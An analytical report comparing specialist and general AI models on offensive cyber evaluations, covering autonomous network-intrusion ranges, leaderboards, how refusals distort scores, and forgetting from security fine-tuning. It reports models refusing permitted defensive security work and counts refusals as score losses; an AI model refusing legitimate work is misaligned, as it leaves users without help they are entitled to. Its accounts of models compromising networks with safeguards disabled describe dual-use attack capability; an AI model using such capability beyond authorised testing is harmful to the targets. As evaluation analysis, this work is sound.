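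The results for both specialists look different when subtasks are counted. Training raised Pentest-R1's whole-task score eightfold, but its subtask score rose only from 29.7% to 33.4%. Untrained Qwen3-32B completed 36.9% of the subtasks but finished half as many tasks as Pentest-R1. The training may have mainly taught the model to finish tasks it had started. Kong and colleagues prefer the whole-task score because an agent can reach the goal by a route the subtask list doesn't include.

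The headline score for xOffense, 79.17%, is the share of subtasks it completed in at least one of five runs. Its average over the five runs is 60.94%. Phung and colleagues compare the 79.17% with 69.05% for Llama 3.1 405B, but the completed counts, 251 for xOffense and 145 for Llama, imply lists of 317 and 210 subtasks. The ten-point lead therefore compares scores on two different lists. The base model's 52.36% comes from the same 317-subtask list as xOffense's score, so the gain from training is better supported.

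Phung and colleagues also ran tests on six complete practice machines and reported the best subtask score from five runs on each. With the library of procedures on, the specialist completed every subtask on two machines. When the library was off, DeepSeek-V3, a general model run in the VulnBot harness, scored highest on those two.

These tests use one target machine at a time, so they don't show whether either specialized model can combine findings across a network. Hackphyr moved between several machines, but only in a simulated game where every valid action succeeds.

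### The AI Security Institute's ranges

General models have progressed much further. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

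GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. In May, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial control system simulation that no earlier model had completed.

The institute then built Zero Energy, a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Building it took five months, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every run that finished. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

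| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
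| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

(Reports of GPT-5.5's result differ. GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) says an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped.)

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, and all the runs were on the same network. Still, the difference from Sol is far too large to be luck. The two Astra models differ more in time and cost than in completions. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

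The AI Security Institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these runs (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026), so the results don't describe what an ordinary user could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, which may have shortened its times. If Sol had the same advantage and still failed every attempt, the error alone can't explain the wins.

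The lack of active defenders is a more serious limit. The Last Ones has none either, and it doesn't penalize a model for setting off alerts. In NetSecGame, even a crude automatic defender cut GPT-4's win rate on three networks by more than half. An agent that succeeds after many failed attempts that set off alerts might do much worse in a company where somebody responds to them.

Every model in the table is a general one. The Decoder reported after the GPT-5.5 tests that the institute sees growing attack skill as increasingly a by-product of better autonomy and programming, without explicit training for it. The models' behavior on Zero Energy fits that view, because they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, which are skills useful well beyond hacking. But outsiders can't see how closed models are trained, and other labs may train their general models on security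 tasks, as the developers of MiMo-V2.6 did.

### The Cyber Weapon Index

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US government contractor Booz Allen, compares 18 American and Chinese models. It combines two scores, one for finding flaws in compiled programs and one for how far a model gets through a seven-stage intrusion into a live company-style network. The testers ran the intrusion test both with and without giving the model login credentials. They scored it from network and machine logs, so a model couldn't earn points by falsely claiming success.

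The index is the plain average of a model's scores for finding flaws and for intrusion. Claude Mythos came first with an index of 80, from scores of 74 and 86. Only Mythos could carry out the full sequence, but four models reached full control of the network's central account system, and 17 of the 18 got into the network. An addendum in a later edition covers tests of newer models and revises the rankings.

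Booz Allen argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk, because an attack harness "can dramatically amplify" what a model can do. Claude Sonnet 4's improvement with the Incalmo harness is a good example. The argument also implies that an index of models can't show which complete system is most dangerous, since a weaker model in a better harness might outperform a stronger one. The company has an interest in the report's wider message that the United States should speed up its work on AI for both attack and defense.

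### Why specialists are missing, and what one can infer

No independently built specialist appears to have a published result on The Last Ones, Cooling Tower or Zero Energy. A review of AI penetration testing, *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), found the same gap in the research it covered. It explains that developers usually don't publish their security-tuned models, and that those they do publish often can't call tools, which an agent on a range must do constantly.

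The small specialists of 2025 would probably fail at The Last Ones, which allows 100 million tokens per attempt. Kong and colleagues trained Pentest-R1 on attempts of eight turns, and it used about 1.6 million tokens on all of Cybench. The model in xOffense has a context window of only about 16,000 tokens, and its team stopped each run after an hour. Summaries of earlier work can help with a short context window, but nothing in the published tests suggests that either model could follow a plan for a day.

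A specialist built on a recent open-weight model is a harder case. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two possible bases for one in July 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute hadn't tuned its setup for either model and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

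Whether security training would get GLM-5.2 past that point depends on why it stalled. The institute says it can't tell from its data whether the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or couldn't sustain a long plan. xOffense's gains suggest that training can teach the skill. Hackphyr fell further behind on longer problems, which suggests that training on short examples doesn't teach the planning, though that evidence is old and comes from a very small model.

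The only favorable sign for specialists on long tasks is Irregular's judgment that GPT-6 Cyber handled them better than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber inherits the planning ability of a frontier model, so the result is weak evidence of what specialized training could do for a weaker base model. Zero Energy might not add much to the comparison either, because the institute's published results don't include GPT-6 Cyber and Astra already completes the range every time. A better model could only improve on Astra's result by finishing sooner or at lower cost.

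The Last Ones could still show whether security training helps open-weight models, because it scores each step and GLM-5.2 is far from finishing. The institute would have to run GLM-5.2 and a security-trained version of it in the same harness and compare the average number of steps completed. At the institute's estimate of $46 per run, ten attempts with each model would cost about $920.

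## Leaderboards run with one harness for all models

Most published comparisons of specialists with general models come from the developer of one of the models. Several organizations now run dozens of models through the same harness and publish a ranking, and a few of these rankings include specialists. Each leaderboard uses the same tasks, harness and definition of success for every model. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, warns that scores from different cyber benchmarks aren't directly comparable because all three differ.

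### Same harness, different fit

A shared harness removes differences in software, but it may suit some models better than others. On *Cyber Model Arena*, a leaderboard from the cloud security company Wiz, the general model Claude Sonnet 5 scored 42% in ADK React, a simple loop with one command-line tool, and 59.3% in Claude Code, the harness made by its developer, Anthropic. Google's general model Gemini 4 Argon scored 77.2% in the simple loop and 77% in Google's harness. Gemini's lead was therefore 35 points in the shared harness, but 18 points when each model ran in its developer's harness.

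A bare harness may lower small models' scores the most. *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) gave six locally run models two tools and five to ten turns to attack a practice web shop. None of the six was a security specialist, though one was Qwen3-32B, the base model of xOffense. McGrath had dropped three smaller models because they couldn't produce reliable tool calls, and he treats the remaining scores as a lower bound because a model can come up with the right attack and still get the format wrong. A specialist trained on its maker's command format could fail the same way in another developer's harness.

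Wiz also tested a specialist, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. The table compares it with Gemini 4 Argon in the simple loop, using pass@1.

| Category | Challenges | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in code | 221 | 65.8% | 57.0% |
| API security | 54 | 85.8% | 85.2% |
| Web CTF puzzles | 29 | 74.7% | 90.8% |
| Cloud security | 23 | 82.6% | 66.7% |
| Plain average of the four | | 77.2% | 74.9% |

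The plain average gives 29 web puzzles the same weight as 221 code challenges. Weighting each challenge equally lowers the general model's score to 71.1% and the specialist's to 65.3%, which widens the general model's lead from 2.3 points to 5.7. The specialist did much better on web puzzles and much worse on cloud tasks, but both categories have so few challenges that either difference could be due to chance.

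Argon is also from a newer generation, and the Flash name usually marks Google's smaller models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of security training. Comparing the security model with the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash would show what the training added. By Wiz's figures, a buyer choosing between Argon and the security model would get slightly better results from Argon, the general model, in most categories and pay less per success ($0.77 compared with $1.62).

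### Sec-ACE

Cisco's Sec-ACE, released on December 2, 2026, is the broadest of these leaderboards. It covers 28 models and 1,294 tasks in four families. Yang and Karbasi used one simple agent with command-line and file tools for three of the families and a different one, mini-SWE-agent, for patching. Antipov (2026), in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*, a Russian-language report, gives the winners:

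| Family | Size | Top model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF puzzles from 2023–2026 | 850 tasks | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9% |
| Exploiting live vulnerable systems | 229 tasks | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9% |
| Investigating intrusions | 37 scenarios, 325 questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6% |
| Patching real flaws | 178 tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7% |

OpenAI's specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, won both families of attack tasks, while general Claude models won both families of defense tasks. This split fits GPT-6 Cyber's training, which focused on exploitable flaws. Investigation takes a different skill, because the agent has to reconstruct what an intruder did from system logs. Even the best models answered only 64.3% of the questions about hunting for threats in Windows logs.

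A program scores three of the families strictly by checking a flag, an objective or an answer key. For patching, a language model judges whether the patch fixes the flaw. Cisco also reports whether a known exploit still works on the patched code and whether the patch passes the project's hidden tests, which makes the model's judgments easier to check.

Antipov names the winners but not the runners-up, so it is hard to tell how much GPT-6 Cyber's two wins mean. With 850 tasks, a lead near the top of the CTF table has a standard error of about 2 points, so a general model that scored 75% or more would be roughly level with GPT-6 Cyber. On the 229 live systems, a model that scored above about 81% would also be roughly level. The only rival CTF score Antipov reports is 63.4%, from GPT-6 Luna, a cheap general model. GPT-6 Cyber leads Luna by 15.5 points, more than seven standard errors, but a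 claim about frontier models should be tested against a stronger general model.

Cisco makes its own specialized security models. SiliconANGLE describes Foundation-sec-8B-Reasoning as an open-weight model optimized for multi-step security analysis, and Cisco also offers Antares, a family of small models built to locate known vulnerabilities in a codebase. The reported Sec-ACE results include neither. A score for the 8-billion-parameter model would be more informative than another win for GPT-6 Cyber, because it would show whether a small specialized model can compete on tasks that its maker chose but also opened to everyone else.

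### Who is missing from the attacking scores

Ten of the 28 models have no attacking scores. For eight of them, the provider refused the tasks or doesn't serve them. These ten models have seven of the eight best defense scores, so they are probably some of the strongest general models in the test. GPT-6 Cyber won the CTF and live-system families against the other 17 models with attacking scores, most of which did worse at defense.

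The missing models might have lost anyway, since a strong defender isn't necessarily a strong attacker. But in OpenAI's own tests on ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber led Astra by only 6.1 points once OpenAI had reduced Astra's refusals, which suggests that a top general model can come close to a specialized one.

Refusals also affect the models that do have attacking scores. A Chinese-language news report, SunMedia's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026), notes that these models still turned down some of the live-system tasks, to varying degrees. If a model refuses a share q of the tasks and solves a share s of the rest, its score is

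s(1 − q).

If a general model were as skilled as GPT-6 Cyber but refused one live-system task in ten, it would score 78.2%, which is 0.9 times GPT-6 Cyber's 86.9%. GPT-6 Cyber would lead by 8.7 points, or 2.5 standard errors, despite having no advantage in skill. Adding tasks would shrink the standard error but not the gap, so this misleading lead would look more certain.

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) shows how much refusals can affect scores, because it counts them as failures and lists some models twice. The benchmark has 60 tasks in which a model must find a flaw and produce an input that triggers it, and 56 in which it must patch a flaw. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked 40th with ordinary access, scoring 55.36%, and 9th under an access program labeled "CVP", scoring 74.58%.

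GPT-6 Astra ranked 45th of 48 models on CyberBench, with an overall score of 41.07%. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that the same model beat the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range. CyberBench's overall scores are consistent with a simple average of its flaw-finding and patching scores. Astra would get exactly 41.07% if it failed all 60 flaw-finding tasks and wrote 46 of the 56 patches (82%) correctly. Other splits would give the same total, but this one matches Astra's 0.0% on ExploitGym with default safeguards.

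An entry listed only as "Daybreak Blue", OpenAI's name for access with fewer refusals, scored 72.98%. If the model was Astra, reducing refusals added 32 points.

Other testers leave out models that refuse. In *DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026), the web hosting company Vercel ran models on 50 files from an undisclosed codebase with 231 known findings. The July ranking omits Claude Fable 5, which Ubl and Dodds call Anthropic's most capable model, because it refused security work, even defensive work. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first, finding 30.7% of the flaws. Omitting Fable 5 is fairer than scoring it zero, but a reader could easily mistake Sol for the best model at this task, when it ranked first only among models that did the work.

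### Whether a refusal is a failure

Some users would say a refused task should score zero. In *Show HN*, a developer posting as dk189 argues that Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models refuse offensive work while the labs reserve their security models for large enterprises, which leaves smaller companies exposed. The developer had a stake in the argument, since the post promoted a rival model further trained on a decade of CTF contests. But Axios also reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models.

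If a refused task should score zero, though, so should a model the user can't get. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, which scored highest in Sec-ACE's attacking families, only to approved defenders, so a small company without that approval can't use it. An organization that can pass OpenAI's vetting may also be able to get a general model that refuses less, in which case the default scores are for a model it wouldn't use.

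Refusal rates also depend on policy, and a provider can change them without changing the model's weights, so a ranking that doesn't separate refusals from skill may be out of date as soon as a filter changes. The most useful leaderboard would publish the overall score, the number of refusals and the score on attempted tasks. The score on attempted tasks could still overstate a model's skill if the tasks it refuses are harder than the ones it accepts.

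Vals AI publishes refusal counts and marks results affected by fallback, where a different model answers in place of the one under test. Readers can choose to count those answers as failures. Without that correction, a general model's score could partly reflect another model's answers.

### BB Arena

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) gives independent specialists a harder test. Each model attacks 100 web and API labs without source code or hints. A lab has four stages, from the first break to a completed attack, and counts as solved only if the model proves all four. The model gets one retry. The labs are private, so models can't have memorized the answers. However, BB Arena also sells labs for AI training, which could help its customers' models on later versions of the test.

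The November 25 results include two models from the security company Audn, called Warlock and Necromicon:

| Place | Model | Labs solved | Stages proved, of 400 | Total cost | Cost per solved lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5 | 22 | 178 | $923 | $41.97 |
| 2 | Grok 4.6 | 21 | 175 | $399 | $19.01 |
| 3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 168 | $33.42 | $1.59 |
| 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 129 | $194 | $16.19 |
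| 8 | Warlock | 10 | 109 | $439 | $43.88 |
| 16 | Necromicon | 7 | 90 | $493 | $70.42 |

Warlock trails Opus 5 by 12 labs, or 2.3 standard errors, and Necromicon trails it by 15 labs, or 3.1 standard errors. Both gaps are probably real. Warlock's two-lab deficit to GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance. Warlock ranks 8th by whole labs but 11th by stages.

BB Arena lists both Audn models as proprietary and doesn't name a base model or training method for either. Each could be a specialist in the strict sense, with further security training, or a general model that Audn sells on different access terms. As with the alias models, outsiders can't work out how much any security training helped.

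Many of the strongest general models are missing here too. BB Arena doesn't rank a configuration (one model at one level of reasoning effort) if refusals stopped it in more than 10 labs, and that rule removed 11 of the 31 it tested. The ranked list has no Claude Fable or Opus 5.5, no GPT-6 Astra and no Gemini model. GPT-6 Cyber isn't on it either. Adding strong models could only push Warlock and Necromicon further down, so the missing rivals make the specialists' losses on BB Arena more convincing, whereas on Sec-ACE they make the specialist's win less impressive.

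The Audn models might have solved a few more labs under different conditions. Fourteen of the 20 ranked models averaged between 23 and 26 minutes per lab, which suggests that many runs hit a time limit. Warlock produced 35.5 tokens per second, compared with 145.8 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 1.4% of Warlock's API calls failed, the highest share of any ranked model. But slow service can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was even slower and solved 12 labs.

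The order of the general models also changes a lot between leaderboards. Opus 5 is first on BB Arena and 32nd on CyberBench. GPT-6 Sol is second on CyberBench and 18th on BB Arena. Claude Haiku 5.5 is sixth on CyberBench but solved no labs on BB Arena, where it spent an average of 2.5 minutes on each. BB Arena recorded no refusals for GPT-6 Sol or Claude Haiku 5.5, so they may have given up early, or attacking a live web application may need different skills from crashing a program whose source code is available. A specialist's rank on one leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of its rank on another.

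### What a solved task costs

Price was one of the better arguments for small specialized models in 2025. Cyber-Zero-32B, for example, solved tasks for a tiny fraction of what Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an expensive general model, and cheap general models have since become much better.

On Sec-ACE, the average cost of a CTF task ranged from $0.06 with GPT-6 Luna to $3.84 with the most expensive model, or about $51 versus $3,260 for all 850 tasks. Luna scored 63.4%, higher than the three most expensive models. On CyberBench, Luna came fifth with 76.25% at $0.13 per test. MiMo V2.6 Flash, an open-weight general model, scored 75.36% at $0.05, and Qwen 3.8 27B, which is slightly smaller than the CTF specialists of 2025, scored 67.80% at $0.99.

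The BB Arena figures are worse for specialists. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved twice as many labs as Warlock for about a thirteenth of the total cost. Its weights are also open, so a company with enough hardware could keep its data in-house, as it could with a small specialist model.

GPT-6 Cyber could still be worth using despite Luna's low cost, since it solved about 132 more CTF tasks. Antipov gives no cost for it, but at an assumed $1 per task, the full set would cost $850, and the extra spending over Luna alone would come to about $6 per additional task solved. A team that would otherwise pay a person to work on those tasks would gladly pay that.

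Such a team could do better still by running Luna first and sending only the failures to GPT-6 Cyber. Luna left about 311 puzzles unsolved, so the total cost would be about $362, and the pair should solve at least as many as GPT-6 Cyber alone. This works well for CTF tasks because the flag shows immediately whether an attempt succeeded. In a search for unknown flaws, the team wouldn't know which ones Luna missed, so it would have to run GPT-6 Cyber on everything.

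The cost argument for small specialists is strongest for narrow jobs done at huge volume, such as checking every function in a large codebase with a model like SuperIntel's. Scanning whole codebases is a similar market. Vercel's Ubl and Dodds estimate that one full pass over a production codebase costs roughly $1,200 with Kimi K3, which found 14.7% of the known flaws, and over $5,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which found 30.7%. A specialist that matched Kimi K3's results for $100 would be worth running on every release, even though it would miss most of the flaws.

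## What narrow training costs in general reasoning and tool use

Further training on security material can make a model worse at other things, which is called catastrophic forgetting. This could explain why small specialists do well on single functions and high-school puzzles but fall behind on longer jobs, though there is little direct evidence so far that security training often causes it. A recent family of security models lost almost nothing on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, but those tests don't involve using tools.

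### How a model forgets

A language model uses many of the same weights to write code, do arithmetic and follow a request to answer in one sentence. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the model's error on a batch of examples. If the batch contains only security examples, the step doesn't account for how the adjustment affects other skills.

Let L_new be the error on the security examples, L_old the error on some older skill and η the size of the step. A simple training step changes the weights by −η∇L_new, where the gradient ∇ records how fast the error rises as each weight rises. To a first approximation, the error on the older skill then changes by

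−η (∇L_old · ∇L_new).

If the two gradients mostly agree, the product in brackets is positive and security training also improves the older skill, but if they conflict, the older skill gets slightly worse. The damage can add up over thousands of steps because the data contain no examples of the older skill to correct the weights. The problem is much older than language models, and *Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2025) cites early work on "catastrophic interference" in neural networks that learned one task after another.

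Training on security data may damage long reasoning, because many examples pair a question with a short answer. A model trained on them may answer immediately, even on problems it could have solved by reasoning step by step. The loss can be large, as in Cyber-Zero's experiment, where training on overly clean transcripts cut a model's score on high-school puzzles by 26 points.

Narrow training can also weaken instruction following and tool calls, for a different reason. If every training example has the same layout, the model may produce that layout whatever the user asks for, even when a harness requires a tool call in a different format.

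A change in how a model formats its answers can also look like a loss of knowledge. Cisco's *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) tests whether general instruction training reduced a model's security knowledge. According to the report, such training often makes models give long answers even when the examples in the prompt are short. Cisco left out one short-answer test because this would have distorted the results. On the other three tests, scores barely changed after the training.

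Some apparent losses come from missing or weaker instruction training rather than from forgetting. A developer can start from a raw model, which has only learned to predict text, or from a finished one that has also had instruction training. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) cites a finding from the work on CyberPal 2.0, a family of small security models, that fine-tuning a raw model produced gains 2.7 times as large as fine-tuning a finished one. But a developer that starts from a raw model must do the instruction training itself, and may not do it as well as the original lab did. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, for example, can't follow precise instructions because Cisco only added that training in the next version.

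### Small errors in long tasks

Even a slight loss of reliability matters in long tasks, such as those on a cyber range, because failures accumulate. If one bad step ruins a 50-step task, a model that gets 99% of steps right finishes about 61% of such tasks (0.99⁵⁰), while one that gets 97% right finishes about 22% (0.97⁵⁰). A test of single steps would show a drop of only two percentage points.

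If a task has n steps and a small error rate e per step, the chance of success is roughly exp(−ne). Raising the error rate by two percentage points therefore cuts the success rate by a factor of about 2.7 on a 50-step task and 7.4 on a 100-step task, almost regardless of the initial error rate.

Security training can therefore make a model better at the security steps of a hacking task and still lower the share of tasks it completes. Suppose 10 of the 50 steps need security skill and the other 40 are ordinary work, such as reading files and keeping notes. A general model that gets 95% of the security steps and 99% of the ordinary steps right finishes 0.95¹⁰ × 0.99⁴⁰, or 40%, of the tasks. If security training cuts the error rate on security steps from 5% to 2% but raises it on ordinary steps from 1% to 2%, the specialist finishes 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%.

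If a model fixes 80% of its errors, the success rates for 99% and 97% reliability become about 90% and 74%. But narrow training could also damage a model's ability to fix its errors. A model with 99% reliability that fixes only half its errors would finish 78% of tasks instead of 90%, even though it makes no more mistakes than before.

### Security models on general tests

The best before-and-after figures come from *MiST*. Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) started with Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They had another model rewrite a small collection of security documents as textbook chapters, explanations, and short questions and answers, then trained the Qwen3 models on the result. Next they trained them on a mixture of security and general instructions, and finally on general examples of better and worse answers.

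| Test | Qwen3-8B | MiST-8B | Qwen3-32B | MiST-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (school science) | 77.1 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 96.2 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 89.7 | 90.0 | 94.0 | 93.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.4 | 74.9 | 81.6 | 82.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.0 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| Security tests, average | 48.6 | 61.7 | 54.6 | 63.2 |

The largest loss was 1.5 points, for the smaller model on IFEval. That test has about 540 prompts, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points and the loss could easily be due to chance. MiST-32B lost at most half a point on any of these tests, while its security average rose by 8.6 points.

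The 32-billion-parameter result is more informative. Ovadia and colleagues made MiST-32B from the finished Qwen3-32B, so the table shows the same model before and after security training. They made MiST-8B from the raw version of Qwen3-8B but compared it with Alibaba's finished version. That compares two ways of finishing the same raw model, so it can't show what security training erased.

Both models also gained a surprising amount on school science, which has little to do with security. The general instruction data probably caused much of that gain, or the models may have become better at answering multiple-choice questions. The scores reflect the whole training program, so gains from the general data could be offsetting losses from the security data. Repeating the program without the security material would separate the two effects.

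The evaluation also doesn't test extended reasoning or coding, the abilities that seem most at risk. Ovadia and colleagues switched off reasoning modes wherever they could, and none of the four general tests in the table measures coding.

Older evidence also shows small losses, though the gains were small too. *CySecBERT* (2022) describes a much earlier kind of language model adapted to security text. The model lost an average of about 0.05 points on standard language tasks, which the paper describes as too little to count as catastrophic forgetting. But its largest gain on a security task was 0.027. The tasks differ, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but a user who needed both kinds of work might reasonably have preferred the original model.

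The MiST paper gives only security scores for several better-known security models, so it can't show what they lost elsewhere. On the same average of 13 security measures, Foundation-Sec-8B scored 53.5, RedSage-8B 56.5, the 70-billion-parameter version of Primus 56.5 and the 20-billion-parameter version of CyberPal 2.0 58.5. Qwen3-32B, without security training, scored 54.6, so a buyer able to run a model that size would gain little or nothing on these tests from the first three.

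Cisco's evaluation of Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning includes general-purpose tests "to verify that specialization does not compromise general intelligence", according to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026). It also compares the model after imitation training with the final version after reinforcement learning. This comparison is useful because a developer who tests only the final model can't tell which stage caused any loss of general ability.

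### CyberGym and the coding models

Models tuned to repair software failed strikingly on the CyberGym benchmark. People sometimes cite this result more broadly, as evidence that narrow training makes models worse at security.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects, taken from the records of a Google service that automatically tests software with random inputs. In the main version of the test, the agent gets the flawed code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code, while the median description has 24 words. The benchmark covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, because existing tools can reliably detect these errors when a program runs.

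CyberGym tested eleven models in OpenHands, a general coding harness, with up to 100 steps per task. Three were 32-billion-parameter models tuned for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent fixes reported bugs in existing software. None of the three solved more than 2.0% of CyberGym's tasks, or about 30, while Claude Sonnet 4, a general model, solved 17.9%.

The tasks themselves probably explain this result. Repairing a bug often takes a small, local change, whereas CyberGym requires the agent to trace how data travels through a whole program to reach the flaw. An unfamiliar harness can't explain the result, because the three models had been optimized for OpenHands.

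In CyberGym, skill at one kind of coding task transferred poorly to another, but the result doesn't show that the tuning made the models worse. CyberGym didn't test the untuned versions of these models, which might also have scored 2% or less. Some of the general models it tested were much larger, so size could account for much of the gap. None of the three tuned models was a security model, so the result isn't evidence about security fine-tuning either.

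Cyber-Zero's tests come closer to the missing comparison. In them, a different model tuned for software repair solved about half as many puzzles as a general model of the same size and family. That looks more like a real loss, though it too came from training on coding data.

An agent's habits can also lower its score. OpenAI's o4-mini, a general reasoning model, solved only about 2.5% of CyberGym because it often stopped after asking the user for confirmation, and there was no user to answer. A model that picked up a habit like that from fine-tuning would score much lower even if it understood the code as well as before.

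CyberGym's step counts are loosely consistent with errors accumulating over long tasks. Agents succeeded more often in the early steps and failed more often as they approached the limit of 80 to 100 steps. However, this pattern could also arise because harder tasks take longer to solve.

### Tool use

The idea that narrow training damages tool use is mostly an assumption. MiST has good general scores, but Ovadia and colleagues say they didn't comprehensively evaluate it on tool use or long agentic work, so those scores don't show whether its tool use suffered. The earlier finding that published security models often can't call tools is also inconclusive, because some of their base models may not have been able to call tools either.

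A test of security models on long tasks also lacks a comparison between each specialist and its own base model, so it can't show whether security training caused the specialists' poor results. Shaikh and colleagues had language models attack a simulated company network for up to 500 steps while automated defenders responded. Foundation-Sec and DeepHat, another security model, compromised the network only to a limited extent. But the general models also failed to sustain an attack, and the paper describes losing track of the situation and repeating actions as weaknesses of language models in general.

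Training on an agent's actions improves measured tool use, at least in a familiar setting. Cyber-Zero's models got stuck in loops less often after training, and their CTF scores rose. It is unclear whether they became worse at using other tools in other harnesses. An easy check would be to run the base model and the specialist on an ordinary office or coding task and count the failed tool calls.

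Frontier labs' cyber variants show little sign of having lost general ability. Irregular judged GPT-6 Cyber better than its base model on long tasks, and the cyber variants don't seem to exceed their permitted scope more often than general models do. The clearest measured drawback is modest. GPT-5.6-Cyber lost to Sol on one internal test, and OpenAI blamed the model's shorter, less detailed reports. These results may not carry over to smaller developers, because a lab that owns the base model can repeat as much of its original training as it likes.

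### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest remedy is to keep some general examples in the training data, which researchers call replay. The training then minimizes a weighted sum,

(1 − λ) L_new + λ L_old,

where λ is the weight on the general examples. Now a step that damages an older skill raises part of the total, and the training pushes back. The difficulty is that this only protects skills that the general examples cover. A developer who mixes in chat conversations but no tool calls could preserve the model's manners and lose its tool use.

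Ovadia and colleagues used replay throughout MiST's training, with 50,000 general examples in the first stage and more in the later ones. They suspect this is why the models kept their general abilities. That is likely, given how little MiST-32B lost, but confirming it would require training the same model without the general data. Replay also didn't prevent the model from learning security. MiST-8B did better on nearly all benchmarks than a version trained on about twice as much raw security text, although both versions got the same instruction training afterward.

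An adapter limits forgetting by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of extra ones. In the most common design, the developer adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 weights to train, or 0.8% of the original's 16.8 million. This restricts what training can change, though even a small adapter can alter every answer the model gives. The user can also switch the adapter off and get the original model back exactly, so an agent could use it only for the security steps of a task.

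Merging happens after training. The developer takes a point between the old and new weights,

θ_merged = θ_base + α(θ_specialist − θ_base),

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, the merged model has half of every change. The hope is that it keeps most of the security skill and recovers most of what it lost, and a developer can cheaply test several values of α to see whether that is so. MiST's results don't bear on adapters or merging, so for security models the benefit of either is a reasonable expectation more than a finding.

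Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than imitation because the model practices on its own attempts instead of text somebody else wrote. Ovadia and colleagues measured part of this effect by training MiST-8B and Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on three security tasks and tracking the KL divergence, a measure of how much a model's outputs change from those of the starting model. MiST reached higher accuracy with less change. Less change should mean less damage to other skills, but the experiment used reinforcement learning on both models, so it doesn't test whether imitation would have caused more forgetting.

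Pentest-R1's gains came from reinforcement learning, so the method can teach security skills. But a reward that covers only security does no more to preserve a model's other skills than training on security examples does.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, took the opposite approach in October 2026 with its general model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before releasing the weights, it removed cyber-related material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept the general coding work, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it didn't want a freely available model to push the limits of cyber capability.

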